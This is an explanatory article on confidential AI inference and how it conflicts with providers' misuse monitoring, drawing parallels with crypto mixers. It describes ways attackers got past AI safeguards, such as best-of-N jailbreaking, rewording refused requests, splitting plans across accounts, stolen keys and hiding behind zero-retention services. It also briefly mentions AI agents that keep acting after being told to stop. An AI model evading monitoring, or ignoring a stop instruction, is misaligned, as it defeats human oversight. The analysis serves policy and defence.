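# Confidential AI inference and misuse monitoring: lessons from crypto mixers

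## Why private AI use and misuse monitoring conflict

Most people use large AI models over the internet. A user sends a prompt, which can include text, images or files, to the model's provider, the company that runs the model on machines it owns or rents. In an ordinary service, the provider can read both the prompt and the model's response. Confidential inference runs the model so that neither the provider nor the host of the machines can read them. This protects users' secrets, but it also removes the access that providers have relied on for misuse monitoring, the detection of harmful uses of their models. Cryptocurrency users and the authorities that police financial crime had a similar conflict some years earlier over tools that hide payments.

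A hospital's doctors may want a model to summarise patient records, while its lawyers want nobody outside the hospital to see those records. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Healthcare with US hospitals* named HCA Healthcare, Cedars-Sinai and Boston Children's Hospital among the American institutions deploying a medical version of OpenAI's chatbot in January 2026.

Suppose that an attacker uses the same model to prepare a break-in at that hospital. In one session, the attacker asks which versions of a records system have known flaws. In another session, the attacker uses a second account to ask for a script that checks which version a server runs. A few days later, the attacker uses a third account to get help with code that copies files in bulk. A systems administrator might send any one of these requests, so only someone who can compare them would see a plan. The attacker may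 even use the hospital's own account. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) that some attempted misuse had involved stolen credentials of business customers, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

Providers say they store prompts to detect patterns that span many requests. One example in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, a policy for the company's most capable models, is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. An automated check that examines each request alone and then discards it cannot detect the repetition. Anthropic also lists state espionage and data extortion campaigns. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026)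 lists people who coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research, and AI agents that keep acting after a user has told them to stop. Neither document gives figures for how many attacks a check of single requests would have missed, so readers have to take the companies' word for the size of the problem.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring that prompts and responses from these models be kept for 30 days. The rule also covered organisations that previously had zero data retention (ZDR), a contractual promise not to keep prompts or responses after processing a request. Anthropic expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to a risk report that Axios quoted in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult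 to use the models under this rule, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since turned to arrangements in which the customer holds the stored data. Anthropic's version entered public beta in November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026).

The hospital wants more privacy than the law requires. American health privacy law lets a hospital share records with a vendor that signs a suitable agreement. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) accepted patient data through its API, the interface by which other software calls a model, only from customers with ZDR or a similar control that keeps most content out of its abuse logs. The OpenAI developer documentation now also permits such data under Safety Retention, which the company can impose on a particular customer to investigate or prevent severe risks. Under Safety Retention, staff can read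 content that OpenAI's classifiers have flagged. A hospital can therefore comply with the law while OpenAI staff read some of its prompts.

### Who can read a prompt

Ordinary services encrypt prompts in transit and at rest. Encryption in transit scrambles a message between the user's device and the service, so the operator of a café's wireless network cannot read it. That protection ends when the message arrives, because the service must unscramble it to use it. For requests to OpenAI's dedicated American and European addresses, this happens in the chosen region on the systems of Cloudflare, a network company. Encryption at rest scrambles stored copies. It protects them from a thief who steals a disk, but not from a company that holds the key or an employee to whom the company gives access.

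A prompt is unencrypted while the model processes it. The model produces its answer by multiplying numbers that represent the prompt with its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. As Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs explained in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), this arithmetic requires full access to the inputs, outputs and parameters. Mathematical methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but the two companies judged them too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. Whoever controls the machine can therefore copy the prompt. ZDR does not prevent this, because it governs only what the provider keeps afterwards. Confidential inference is an attempt to prevent it by using processors whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read.

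The company that owns the machine often doesn't own the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish a model owner, a data owner (here the hospital) and a service provider, typically a cloud company, and each has reason to distrust the others. The hospital wants to hide its records from both companies, and the model owner wants to hide its parameters from the cloud company. The cloud company wants to assure both that it cannot see the records or the parameters.

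The provider's own staff are among those who can read users' conversations today. For its consumer services, OpenAI lets a limited number of authorised employees, and outside contractors bound by confidentiality, open users' content to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. OpenAI does not train on business customers' API data by default, but its abuse logs may hold their prompts and responses for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or the prevention of harm requires it. Anthropic's June rules for business data are narrower. Approved reviewers may open a conversation only if the system has flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer has asked in writing. Their tools block copying, and a log they cannot alter records every access. Each company sets these limits on itself, and customers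 mostly have to trust that it follows them.

A cloud host may run its own review. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. When its systems detect possible violations, it may capture a sample of prompts and responses, which a Microsoft reviewer can examine. Customers who have highly confidential data, or who lack the right to permit such a review, can apply to have it changed. Microsoft warns them that its detection of abuse may be less accurate without human review.

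Courts can also read users' conversations with AI. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in Manhattan, ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect a defendant's exchanges with the consumer version of Claude, in part because they were not confidential, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026). FBI agents had found documents containing the exchanges on devices they seized from a house in Dallas, according to Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026). Encryption on the provider's side would therefore not have kept the exchanges from the prosecution.

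Other cases involve the provider's own records. In the copyright suit that The New York Times and other newspapers brought against OpenAI, the publishers asked for a sample of 120 million ChatGPT conversations, and the company negotiated the number down to 20 million, as Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Almost none of the users who wrote them were involved in the dispute. OpenAI produced the sample in December 2025, allegedly with so many redactions that the court called it unusable.

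On December 3, 2026, a federal judge in California went further and ordered OpenAI to make one user's conversations public. The user had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February, and survivors, families and the provincial government are suing the company for negligence. The Canadian Press, in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), reported that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act, an American law against disclosing users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT at all. The judge held back only the passages on weapons and explosives. This is one district court's decision about an extreme case, in which the press had already published much of the material, but it shows that a judge can order disclosure despite a company's promise about who reads its logs.

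In the same case, OpenAI saw enough to ban the shooter's account in June 2025 but did not tell the police, for which its chief executive later apologised. The shooter opened a second account. OpenAI's response fell short, but a sealed system would have kept it from seeing anything to act on.

Some researchers doubt that preventing misuse requires giving up privacy. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, calls the choice between verification and privacy "perhaps a false dichotomy" and counts the erosion of personal privacy among the worst ways AI governance could fail. The essay proposes enforcing rules on the process instead. Every run of a model would have to pass through access controls, safety filters and an audit log, and hardware would prove that it did, so nobody would need to read the chats. But a filter that keeps no record of earlier chats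 will miss an attack spread over weeks, so the proposal still needs rules for what the log contains, how long it is kept and who may act on it.

### The same conflict in cryptocurrency

Finance reached these questions from the opposite starting point, a public record of payments. A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin records transfers on a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by thousands of computers around the world rather than by a bank. Anyone can download it and see the sending address, receiving address, amount and time of every transfer ever made. An address is a string of characters with no name attached, but once an employer, a shop or an ex-partner learns whose it is, they can trace its payments back to the first. Someone who receives a salary in Bitcoin and sends part of it to a clinic or a political cause may reveal that payment to the employer.

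Mixers and privacy coins can make cryptocurrency payments hard to trace. A mixer pools many users' cryptocurrency so that an observer cannot readily match a withdrawal to its deposit. A privacy coin, such as Monero or Zcash, is a separate currency whose rules can hide the sender, the receiver or the amount. Both tools are as useful to thieves as to people with ordinary reasons for privacy, because stolen cryptocurrency is otherwise easy to trace and thieves have to hide the trail before they spend it.

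Breaking the trail of criminal proceeds to disguise where they came from is money laundering. Governments fight it largely through intermediaries, the businesses that handle payments or exchange currencies. Anti-money-laundering law requires banks, and in most large economies also cryptocurrency exchanges, to identify their customers, watch for suspicious transactions and report them. In the United States the reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the Treasury. This arrangement depends on a business that can see the payments and that a government can hold responsible. A mixer may be such a business, with an operator who takes custody of users' money. It may also be a program that runs on the blockchain with nobody in control of the funds, in which case it is unclear who, if anyone, has these duties.

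AI providers resemble banks in that they see what their customers do and can refuse to serve them. But most of the monitoring that OpenAI and Anthropic describe enforces their own usage policies rather than legal requirements. A clear exception is child sexual abuse material, which US law requires OpenAI to report, so it keeps suspect images for manual review even when the customer has zero data retention (ZDR).

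Public blockchains and hosted AI services have different privacy defaults, which affects every comparison between the two fields. Everyone can see what users do on a public blockchain, and users add privacy themselves, often without asking permission. With a hosted AI service, the company can see what users do, as can anyone it gives access to or who can compel it to share. Privacy there means removing the company's view, so unless users run a model on their own machines, they need the provider to build a system that prevents it from seeing their activity.

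Mixers and private AI use also leave different evidence behind. When a thief uses a mixer, the ledger still shows money going in and coming out, and an exchange may question someone who tries to convert it to dollars. A provider that can no longer read prompts may still know who pays for the account and how many requests arrive at what hours, but investigators have no public record of the conversation to consult.

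### When a compromise holds up

There are many possible compromises between full exposure and full secrecy, and each can succeed in some respects and fail in others. A government might ban every private AI tool and win every appeal, but leave hospitals with no private AI service to process their records.

The first claim is that the compromise survived in court and in practice. Judges may rule that an agency exceeded its powers or that a developer is liable for what strangers did with a program. Engineers may break the compromise's protection, and firms may abandon it because it costs too much or their customers will not use it. A design that exists only on paper has not yet been tested in these ways.

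To work, monitoring must also reduce misuse rather than move it elsewhere. The Tumbler Ridge ban removed an account, but the user remained on the same service. Someone turned away by every hosted service can still download an open-weight model, which runs without its developer's involvement, and continue unobserved. A fall in detected abuse at one company is therefore weak evidence that misuse has fallen, because abusers may have stopped or left, or the company may have become worse at finding them. Better evidence would come from tracking harm everywhere it could move and comparing it with what would have happened without the monitoring. Such comparisons are rare, so much of the argument in both fields relies on indirect evidence.

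Finally, lawful users must have kept their privacy. For the hospital, this depends on who can later read which records and on what conditions, including readers nobody planned for, such as litigants and thieves. False alarms also count against privacy, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong in a flagged patient's file has still read it. The assessment must also include users who left, since a clinic that stops using a service because it cannot accept the terms keeps its privacy but loses access to the model.

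## How confidential inference works

Confidential inference relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor whose memory the machine's owner and operating system cannot read. Cloud companies divide their servers into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. The program that runs them, called the hypervisor, can normally read each one's memory. AMD's TEE, which both Meta and Google use, encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot access. The model inside still works on readable text, but an administrator who copies the memory from outside gets encrypted data.

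Users also need to know that they have reached a genuine TEE. Remote attestation gives them a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the software the TEE is running. As the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a measurement of its software, a short hash that changes if any part of the software changes. The processor signs the measurement with a key unique to the chip, and the user's device can trace the signature back to the manufacturer.

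### The path of a request

Suppose someone asks WhatsApp to summarise forty unread messages. WhatsApp encrypts chats so that only the people in them can read them. But the phone cannot run a large model, so it has to send the messages to Meta's servers without letting Meta read them. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper updated in October 2026, explains how.

The phone first collects an anonymous credential, a token that proves the phone belongs to a genuine WhatsApp user without showing which one. Apple's equivalent uses blind signatures. The phone disguises a random number, Apple signs the disguised version, and the phone removes the disguise. That leaves a valid signature on a number Apple has never seen, so Apple can recognise its signature later but cannot tell whose phone received it. Meta could identify a person by giving them a marked key, so WhatsApp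 users' phones get the keys from Fastly, an outside network company.

Fastly also runs the relay that hides the phone's network address. The phone adds a layer of encryption to its request that only Meta's gateway can remove. Fastly removes the address and forwards the request. The gateway then removes the outer layer of encryption, checks the token and picks a TEE by location and load. Because the sender's identity is hidden from the gateway, a dishonest employee cannot steer one person's messages to a machine the employee has tampered with.

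Next, the phone checks the TEE. It sends a random number, and the TEE creates a public key and a matching private key that never leaves it. AMD's security processor signs a report that contains the software's measurements and ties them to the public key and the random number. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The phone checks the signature against an AMD key built into the app. It also checks that Cloudflare, another outside company, has recorded the measurements in a log, and that Meta has not withdrawn the software. If a check fails, the phone does not send the messages.

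If the checks succeed, the phone and the TEE set up an encrypted session. A program in the TEE receives the messages, passes them to one or more models in other TEEs and returns the encrypted summary. The TEEs have no lasting storage, so the phone has to resend the earlier turns of a conversation with every request.

| Party | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's credential service | That a WhatsApp user has collected tokens | Which requests the tokens accompany |
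| Fastly, as the relay | The phone's network address and the time of the request | The messages and the summary |
| Meta's gateway | A valid token and the TEE it has picked | The sender, the messages and the summary |
| Programs in the TEEs | The messages and the summary | The phone's network address, if the relay carries the request |
| Cloudflare, as the log keeper | Fingerprints of Meta's software | Users' requests |

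Some traffic is less protected. Once the gateway has picked a TEE, certain features send the encrypted messages directly over Meta's network, which can reveal the phone's IP address to Meta. When a model needs recent information, it writes a search query of up to 100 characters and sends it in readable form to Meta, which forwards it to a search engine. The query is sent without the user's name, but its words may be revealing, for example if they include a rare diagnosis. Users can see the exact queries and can turn searching off.

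### From the processor to the GPU

Large models run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once and are separate from the main processor. A TEE that covered only the main processor would expose the prompt once the GPU began processing it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to include the GPU. One uses a GPU with its own TEE features, which decrypts data internally, disables its debugging tools and produces its own attestation. The other reserves an ordinary GPU for the TEE, but data then travels unencrypted between the two chips, exposing it to some attacks.

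Meta uses NVIDIA's H100, a GPU with its own TEE features. Before the virtual machine accepts any requests, it obtains a signed report from the GPU and compares it with reference values from NVIDIA. If they differ, the virtual machine shuts down. If they match, the main processor and the GPU encrypt everything that passes between them. The phone checks the GPU only indirectly, by checking the software on the main processor that checks the GPU.

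Hardware firewalls inside the GPU close off a protected region of memory, according to Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*. They keep other software out, but the H100 does not encrypt this memory, so someone who managed to tap it physically could read the data. Meta relies on the chip's packaging and the speed of its memory to make that difficult. The links between H100s are also unencrypted, which affects the largest models most because they have to be split across many GPUs. Meta relies on the links' speed and the lack of commercial equipment for tapping them, and it is considering NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, which can encrypt the links. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the links between GPUs out of their analysis.

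### Checking what the code does

Attestation proves which code a TEE runs, but not that the code is harmless. A program that sent its maker a copy of every prompt would have a valid measurement, and a phone would accept it if the maker had put that measurement in the log. Someone independent therefore has to examine the software, and users need assurance that the servers run the version that was examined.

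A software transparency log provides part of that assurance. It is a public list of software measurements that a company can add to but cannot quietly remove entries from. If phones connect only to software on the list, a company cannot secretly run a special version against one person, because that version would leave a public trace. When Apple introduced its system in *Private Cloud Compute* in 2024, it promised to publish every version of the software that handles users' requests, provide tools for running the software on a Mac, and reward people who find flaws. But the log can only expose a dishonest provider after the fact. Apple has up to 90 days after logging a version to publish it, so people may send it private data for weeks before an outsider can examine it.

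Meta's log offers less assurance. Many transparency logs link their entries mathematically so that anyone can detect a deletion. Meta describes its own as a simple log that a third party maintains, so users have to trust that party, Cloudflare, to keep it properly. Meta releases its programs to eligible researchers but doesn't release the models or their system prompts, which are the standing instructions it gives them. Neither contains executable code, but hidden instructions could influence what a model writes in a search query, one of the few ways for words to leave the TEE in readable form.

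Reading the source code is not enough either, because a company could compile a different program from the one it showed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that several parties compile the same source independently and compare the results. This works only if compilation gives exactly the same output each time. If one party controls the build and nobody can repeat it, the others have to trust that party.

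Providers have also paid for outside reviews. Ten consultants from the security firm NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's system, mostly between April and September. They examined the overall design, the encrypted channels and the platform for Google's AI chips. Their scope excluded the AMD-based confidential computing platform, although the system's privacy depends on it. NCC Group (2025) also reviewed Meta's system, including the relay, the attestation, the GPU settings and the logging. Each review covers the software as it stood at the time, but Meta replaces the base software of its virtual machines about once a week. Users have to rely on the log and continuing scrutiny for later versions.

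In *PCC* (2024), the security company Trail of Bits argued that Apple could keep its promise to retain no user data if it used the system only to run models, but that training a model on the data would retain some of it. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues more broadly that users cannot yet fully verify any service of this kind.

### How the designs differ

The companies use similar components but ask users to trust different things.

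| Design | Main hardware | How it hides the user's identity | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Apple chips; since June 2026 also Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres | Outside relay and single-use credential | Published software for every version in use |
| Meta | AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs | Outside relay and anonymous credential | Programs, if Meta accepts the researcher as eligible |
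| Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) | AMD processors and Google's own AI chips | Outside relays and anonymous tokens | Published software fingerprints and summaries of audits |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | Any suitable TEE and AI chip | No such mechanism described | Source code and builds, if the owner opens them |

Apple built its system on its own chips and a stripped-down operating system that has no remote login, even for emergencies. A phone encrypts each request so that only a small group of machines can decrypt it, which means an attacker who broke into one machine could read only a small share of requests. Apple also photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing it, and an outside observer watches the checks when the server reaches the data centre.

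Apple gave up some of this control in June 2026, when it began running its most demanding features on Google's cloud. Apple says in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every Google machine involved. For components that could leak users' data, it requires attestation based on at least two chips from independent manufacturers, so a flaw in Intel's TEE alone should not be enough to fool a phone. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer. According to Google Cloud, the two companies also built an open-source version of the software that runs beneath the virtual machines so that outsiders could inspect it.

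Users of Google's own service have to trust the company more. The service runs Gemini models on Tensor Processing Units, AI chips that Google designs. Google does not describe this platform as a TEE in the usual sense, but says its protections are comparable. A user's device checks the first server, which then checks the servers behind it. Google's internal systems determine which servers pass and issue the keys that prove it. When the service launched in November 2025, outside experts could not inspect the attestation evidence to confirm those results. Google planned to allow this in a later release.

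Anthropic developed its design with Irregular, which was called Pattern Labs when their paper appeared in June 2025. The paper describes how such a system could work and does not announce a service. Much of it concerns protecting the model from theft. The cloud company stores the model's parameters in encrypted form, and a key server releases the key only to a TEE with an acceptable attestation. In one version, the cloud company decrypts the user's prompt before passing it to the TEE, so the system hides the model from the company but not the prompt. A hospital that wants to hide its records from the cloud company would need the other version, in which its own computer encrypts the prompt and only the TEE can decrypt it.

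The paper doesn't describe a relay or anonymous credentials. A hospital with a contract may gain little from hiding its network address, since the provider already knows who pays. But a provider that can recognise the hospital's traffic could send it to a particular machine.

On November 25, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a pilot of the company's own service, Private Inference, with a small group of business customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes a system that processes prompts and responses in "attested confidential environments", hardware that OpenAI cannot see inside. The service is part of a wider set of privacy products that OpenAI introduced in September. The safety system that OpenAI previewed in August is separate, and its announcement did not mention confidential hardware.

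Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, writes in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that the difficulties include handling appeals, responding to incidents and updating software. All three are harder when staff cannot look at what went wrong. Meta's engineers, for example, cannot log in to a failing machine. They work from a limited set of measurements and error messages, from which filters inside the TEE have removed anything Meta has not approved in advance.

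Smaller companies could build such a service without designing their own chips. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source system that attests both the CPU and the GPU. Its developers tested it on Intel and NVIDIA hardware already on sale.

### What it costs

TEEs slow a model down only slightly. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Meta's Llama 2 models with and without TEEs. On Intel processors, TEEs reduced throughput (the amount of text produced per second) by less than 10% in most tests and increased the delay for each token (a word or piece of a word) by up to 20%. On NVIDIA H100 GPUs, throughput fell by 4–8%, and the loss shrank with longer inputs or more simultaneous requests.

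Overhead rose when a model needed more than one processor. With Intel's virtual-machine TEE spread over two processors, throughput fell by 12–24%, partly because the chips had to encrypt everything that passed between them. The output speed of the largest model tested, with 70 billion parameters, fell below an average person's reading speed. Today's leading models run on many GPUs, so the single-GPU figures may understate their overhead.

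The alternatives avoid trusting the hardware but need far more computation. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A hospital could encrypt 3 and 4, a provider could add the encrypted values without the key, and the hospital would decrypt the result as 7. A language model would need billions of such operations for each word. Chrapek and colleagues cite overheads of up to 10,000 times. At the top of that range, an answer that now takes one second would take almost three hours. Even small image-recognition models take minutes to run this way. The method also does not prove that the provider did the right calculation.

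Multi-party computation splits secret data among several companies. To hide the number 12, a hospital could send 57 to one company and −45 to another. Neither share reveals anything alone, and both companies can add or scale their shares without talking to each other. But they have to exchange messages to multiply two hidden numbers, and running a language model requires many such multiplications. The companies can also recover the data if they pool their shares. Chrapek and colleagues consider the method about as impractical for large models as homomorphic encryption.

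*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao et al., 2026) combines a TEE with an ordinary GPU to avoid most of this overhead. The TEE holds E, a table of numbers that represents the user's text. The GPU holds W, the model's parameters. The TEE adds a random mask M and sends E + M to the GPU, which multiplies the sum by W and returns EW + MW. The TEE then subtracts MW to get EW, the required result.

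The TEE has to calculate MW without having access to W. During setup, it sends the GPU a few rows of random numbers and receives each row multiplied by W. It builds every later mask M by combining these rows in secret proportions, so it can calculate MW by combining the products in the same proportions. In the researchers' tests, attacks that had recovered over 97.5% of the user's tokens recovered an average of 1.34% against this method.

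The provider can still read part of the user's data. It knows the original rows, and because there are fewer of them than columns in E, it can find combinations of columns in which the mask always cancels out, exposing the corresponding part of the data. Using enough rows to prevent this would let the user's side solve for W and obtain the model. As described, the method cannot fully protect both the data and the model, and the tests show only that the attacks the researchers tried did poorly. The method also assumes that the provider follows the procedure honestly and that nobody attacks the hardware.

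### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken TEEs. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD TEEs, including keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, and the team showed that this also undermined the attestation of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. A few weeks earlier, researchers led by KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham had used a device that cost about $50 to defeat the protections on servers with an older type of memory. Intel and AMD responded that their TEEs are not designed to withstand such physical attacks.

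Other attacks need no physical access. In January 2026 researchers at CISPA, a German security research centre, disclosed StackWarp, which let someone with administrator control of an AMD server interfere with programs inside its TEEs. AMD treated this as a flaw and issued patches. Phones can then reject servers that run outdated firmware, as they do with WhatsApp. That check does not protect against a physical attack that the manufacturer does not intend to fix.

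The data centre's operator is better placed than anyone to carry out a physical attack, because it controls the guards and locked doors that an outside thief would have to get past. A provider that owns its data centres could attack its own hardware and read prompts as they arrived, without leaving anything unusual in the software log. A provider that rents machines would need the cloud company's help, but the cloud company could also carry out the attack alone.

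Meta and Apple have tried to limit the damage. Meta records the identities of its approved servers in the public log, which should stop an outsider from using a key taken from another AMD machine. This offers little protection from Meta itself, because Meta chooses the servers on the list. The relay and the anonymous credentials help more, because someone who has broken into one machine can read whatever arrives there but cannot easily direct a chosen person's requests to it. Apple designed its system assuming that a skilled attacker might extract data from a machine. Meta says it would consider switching off Private Processing if a weakness had no fix.

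Users also have to trust the chipmakers, because a manufacturer could sign a false attestation. Meta's analysis excludes an attack in which someone colludes with its hardware suppliers. Requiring two independent manufacturers, as Apple does on Google's cloud, makes such collusion harder.

These systems therefore make it difficult, but not impossible, for the provider to read conversations. Their design prevents employees from browsing conversations and leaves no stored prompts for a thief or a court to obtain later. To read new prompts, a provider would have to exploit a flaw, physically attack its own servers, or run software that outsiders could eventually discover. This is much better protection than a promise not to look. But if a hospital worries that a government could force the data centre's operator to cooperate, it still has reason to keep its most sensitive records on its own machines.

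## What misuse monitoring needs to see

A provider that cannot read prompts loses only part of its monitoring. The model refuses some requests. Classifiers, usually smaller models trained to recognise harmful content, check individual exchanges. Other software looks for patterns over days or weeks, and for accounts that the same people control. Human investigators then read conversations and decide what to do.

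These layers need different data, so how well each one works depends on whether the provider cannot keep text, as under ZDR, or cannot read it at all, as under confidential inference.

| Layer | What it needs | If the provider cannot keep text | If the provider cannot read text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's refusal | The current conversation | Works | Works inside the TEE |
| Classifier on one exchange | Text in memory | Works | Works inside the TEE, but the provider learns only what the TEE sends out |
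| Patterns across sessions | Stored text, or features computed from it | Works only with features the provider may keep | Works only if the TEE or the customer keeps a history |
| Links between accounts | Identity, payment and network data | Works | Works if customers use named accounts, but not behind a relay with anonymous tokens |
| Human investigation | Readable text | Past conversations are gone | Fails unless someone hands over the text |

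### Checks on a single conversation

A model can refuse a harmful request without anyone storing anything. But the provider may never learn of the refusal, so it may not notice someone who keeps rewording a request until it succeeds.

Determined users keep trying after a refusal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. When Claude refused requests from a firm selling election manipulation in Malaysia, the firm negotiated milder wording and carried on. Another operator used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

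A classifier can stop an answer that the model would have given. It needs the text only for a moment, so it can run inside the TEE. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, to spread more easily and evade the immune system.

The block stopped that request, but Anthropic learned much more by investigating. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform used a zero-data-retention (ZDR) service to hide content. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator returned within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with ZDR.

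Classifiers also make mistakes. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compared the classifiers Anthropic used at the time with scores from a Claude model. The classifiers flagged 60% of a group of conversations requesting novels with extreme sexual and violent content, but only 31% of a group containing unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged some requests for help with a CV, programmers' questions about security, and discussions of the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Those classifiers are now two years old. The study also treated the Claude model's scores as correct, so the percentages measure disagreement between two automated systems.

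The researchers found these mistakes by analysing real conversations. A provider that cannot do this would have to improve its classifiers with invented examples or conversations that users volunteer. It could run the analysis inside a TEE, but its staff would find it harder to check the results.

Sometimes a conversation does not contain enough information to judge whether it is misuse. Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to study or redesign toxins, work that can lead to painkillers as well as poisons. Its classifier let most of the work through because it was designed to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably determine intent in such research, and that judging intent also requires information about the user's account and institution.

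### Patterns across sessions and accounts

A provider could connect the hospital attacker's requests without storing their text. It could instead store features, such as a topic label for each conversation or a count of refused requests. This reveals less about users, but the provider has to choose the features in advance. A count of requests about malware would show that someone was persistent, but an investigator could not use it to search last month's conversations for a technique discovered today.

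Anthropic ran such a search on 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts, some with notable potential for harm. Most were ordinary civilian science, so the search also exposed the work of scientists doing nothing dangerous.

In another case, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents. Each request seemed "individually mundane", according to Anthropic, but together they showed an attempt to obtain restricted European goods through other countries, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The case is weaker evidence for long-term storage because the user also had Claude write briefings that openly described evading European trade controls. Checking a single exchange that produced one of these briefings could have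 caught the plan.

Providers link accounts through email addresses, payment cards, network addresses and the timing of requests. Much of this information remains available under ZDR. OpenAI, for example, still collects account, usage and billing data. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes at least one person who registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages, a match that can be made without reading any prompts.

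A provider could make the same match under confidential inference if its customers signed in and paid under their own names. It could not do so with a system like WhatsApp's, which hides the sender. A provider using confidential hardware can therefore monitor more when it knows who its customers are, but those customers have less privacy.

Account data can also point to the wrong person. A French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. According to Anthropic, the attacker's tools mixed this activity with the key owners' own traffic. Payment records would have led investigators to the victims of the theft.

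Human investigators have to resolve such cases. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that their leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. In one case, OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on its own platform. Anthropic then found a Claude account producing batches of 50 political tweets for Kenya, written to look like spontaneous opinion. Under confidential inference, OpenAI could still have sent the tip, but Anthropic could not have read the tweets to confirm it.

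### Operations that no single exchange revealed

In April 2026 Anthropic found a Chinese app studio running more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, although the studio advertised the service as fully human. The studio hired real people for video calls and other tasks the personas could not do. The apps charged users for continued messaging.

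The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money. Claude stayed in character in almost every conversation Anthropic sampled. Anthropic does not say what first alerted it, but most of the accounts belonged to networks that resell access to AI models, and it often disrupts such networks through general checks for account abuse. It banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies and with Apple and Google. Account data alone could have exposed the reselling, but investigators needed the conversations, or the apps themselves, to recognise the fraud.

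The largest case by volume involved distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day. Many of the requests were for ordinary work such as software engineering, but they carried the same added instruction to make Claude write out its reasoning.

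To find such campaigns, Anthropic looks for irregular account activity and runs classifiers that detect attempts to extract a model's abilities. After it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. OpenAI has reported a similar campaign involving more than 15,000 accounts, according to *ChatGPT under attack?* (The News International, 2026). A provider that could not read the requests might still notice their volume and the links between the accounts, but it would struggle to tell a copying campaign from heavy use by a reseller's ordinary customers.

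Some evidence of misuse is public. On September 11, 2025, websites in a network of about 70 fake news outlets published almost identical articles on the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes. Some 250 fake accounts on X promoted the network's work. Anthropic spotted the coordination, traced it to a Claude account and banned the organisation behind it. A provider could notice such a pattern without reading any prompts, but it would still need a way to connect the websites to a customer.

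Even a provider that can read everything on its own service may see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers rarely limit themselves to one platform and may use different AI models for different steps. The dating apps used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for images and to suggest replies to the hired workers.

### Why summaries of usage are not enough

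Anthropic built Clio to learn how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. A model first writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar descriptions and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. Another model gives each remaining group a title and a summary, and a final check removes any that contain private information. Staff might learn that many people want help debugging code without learning who they are.

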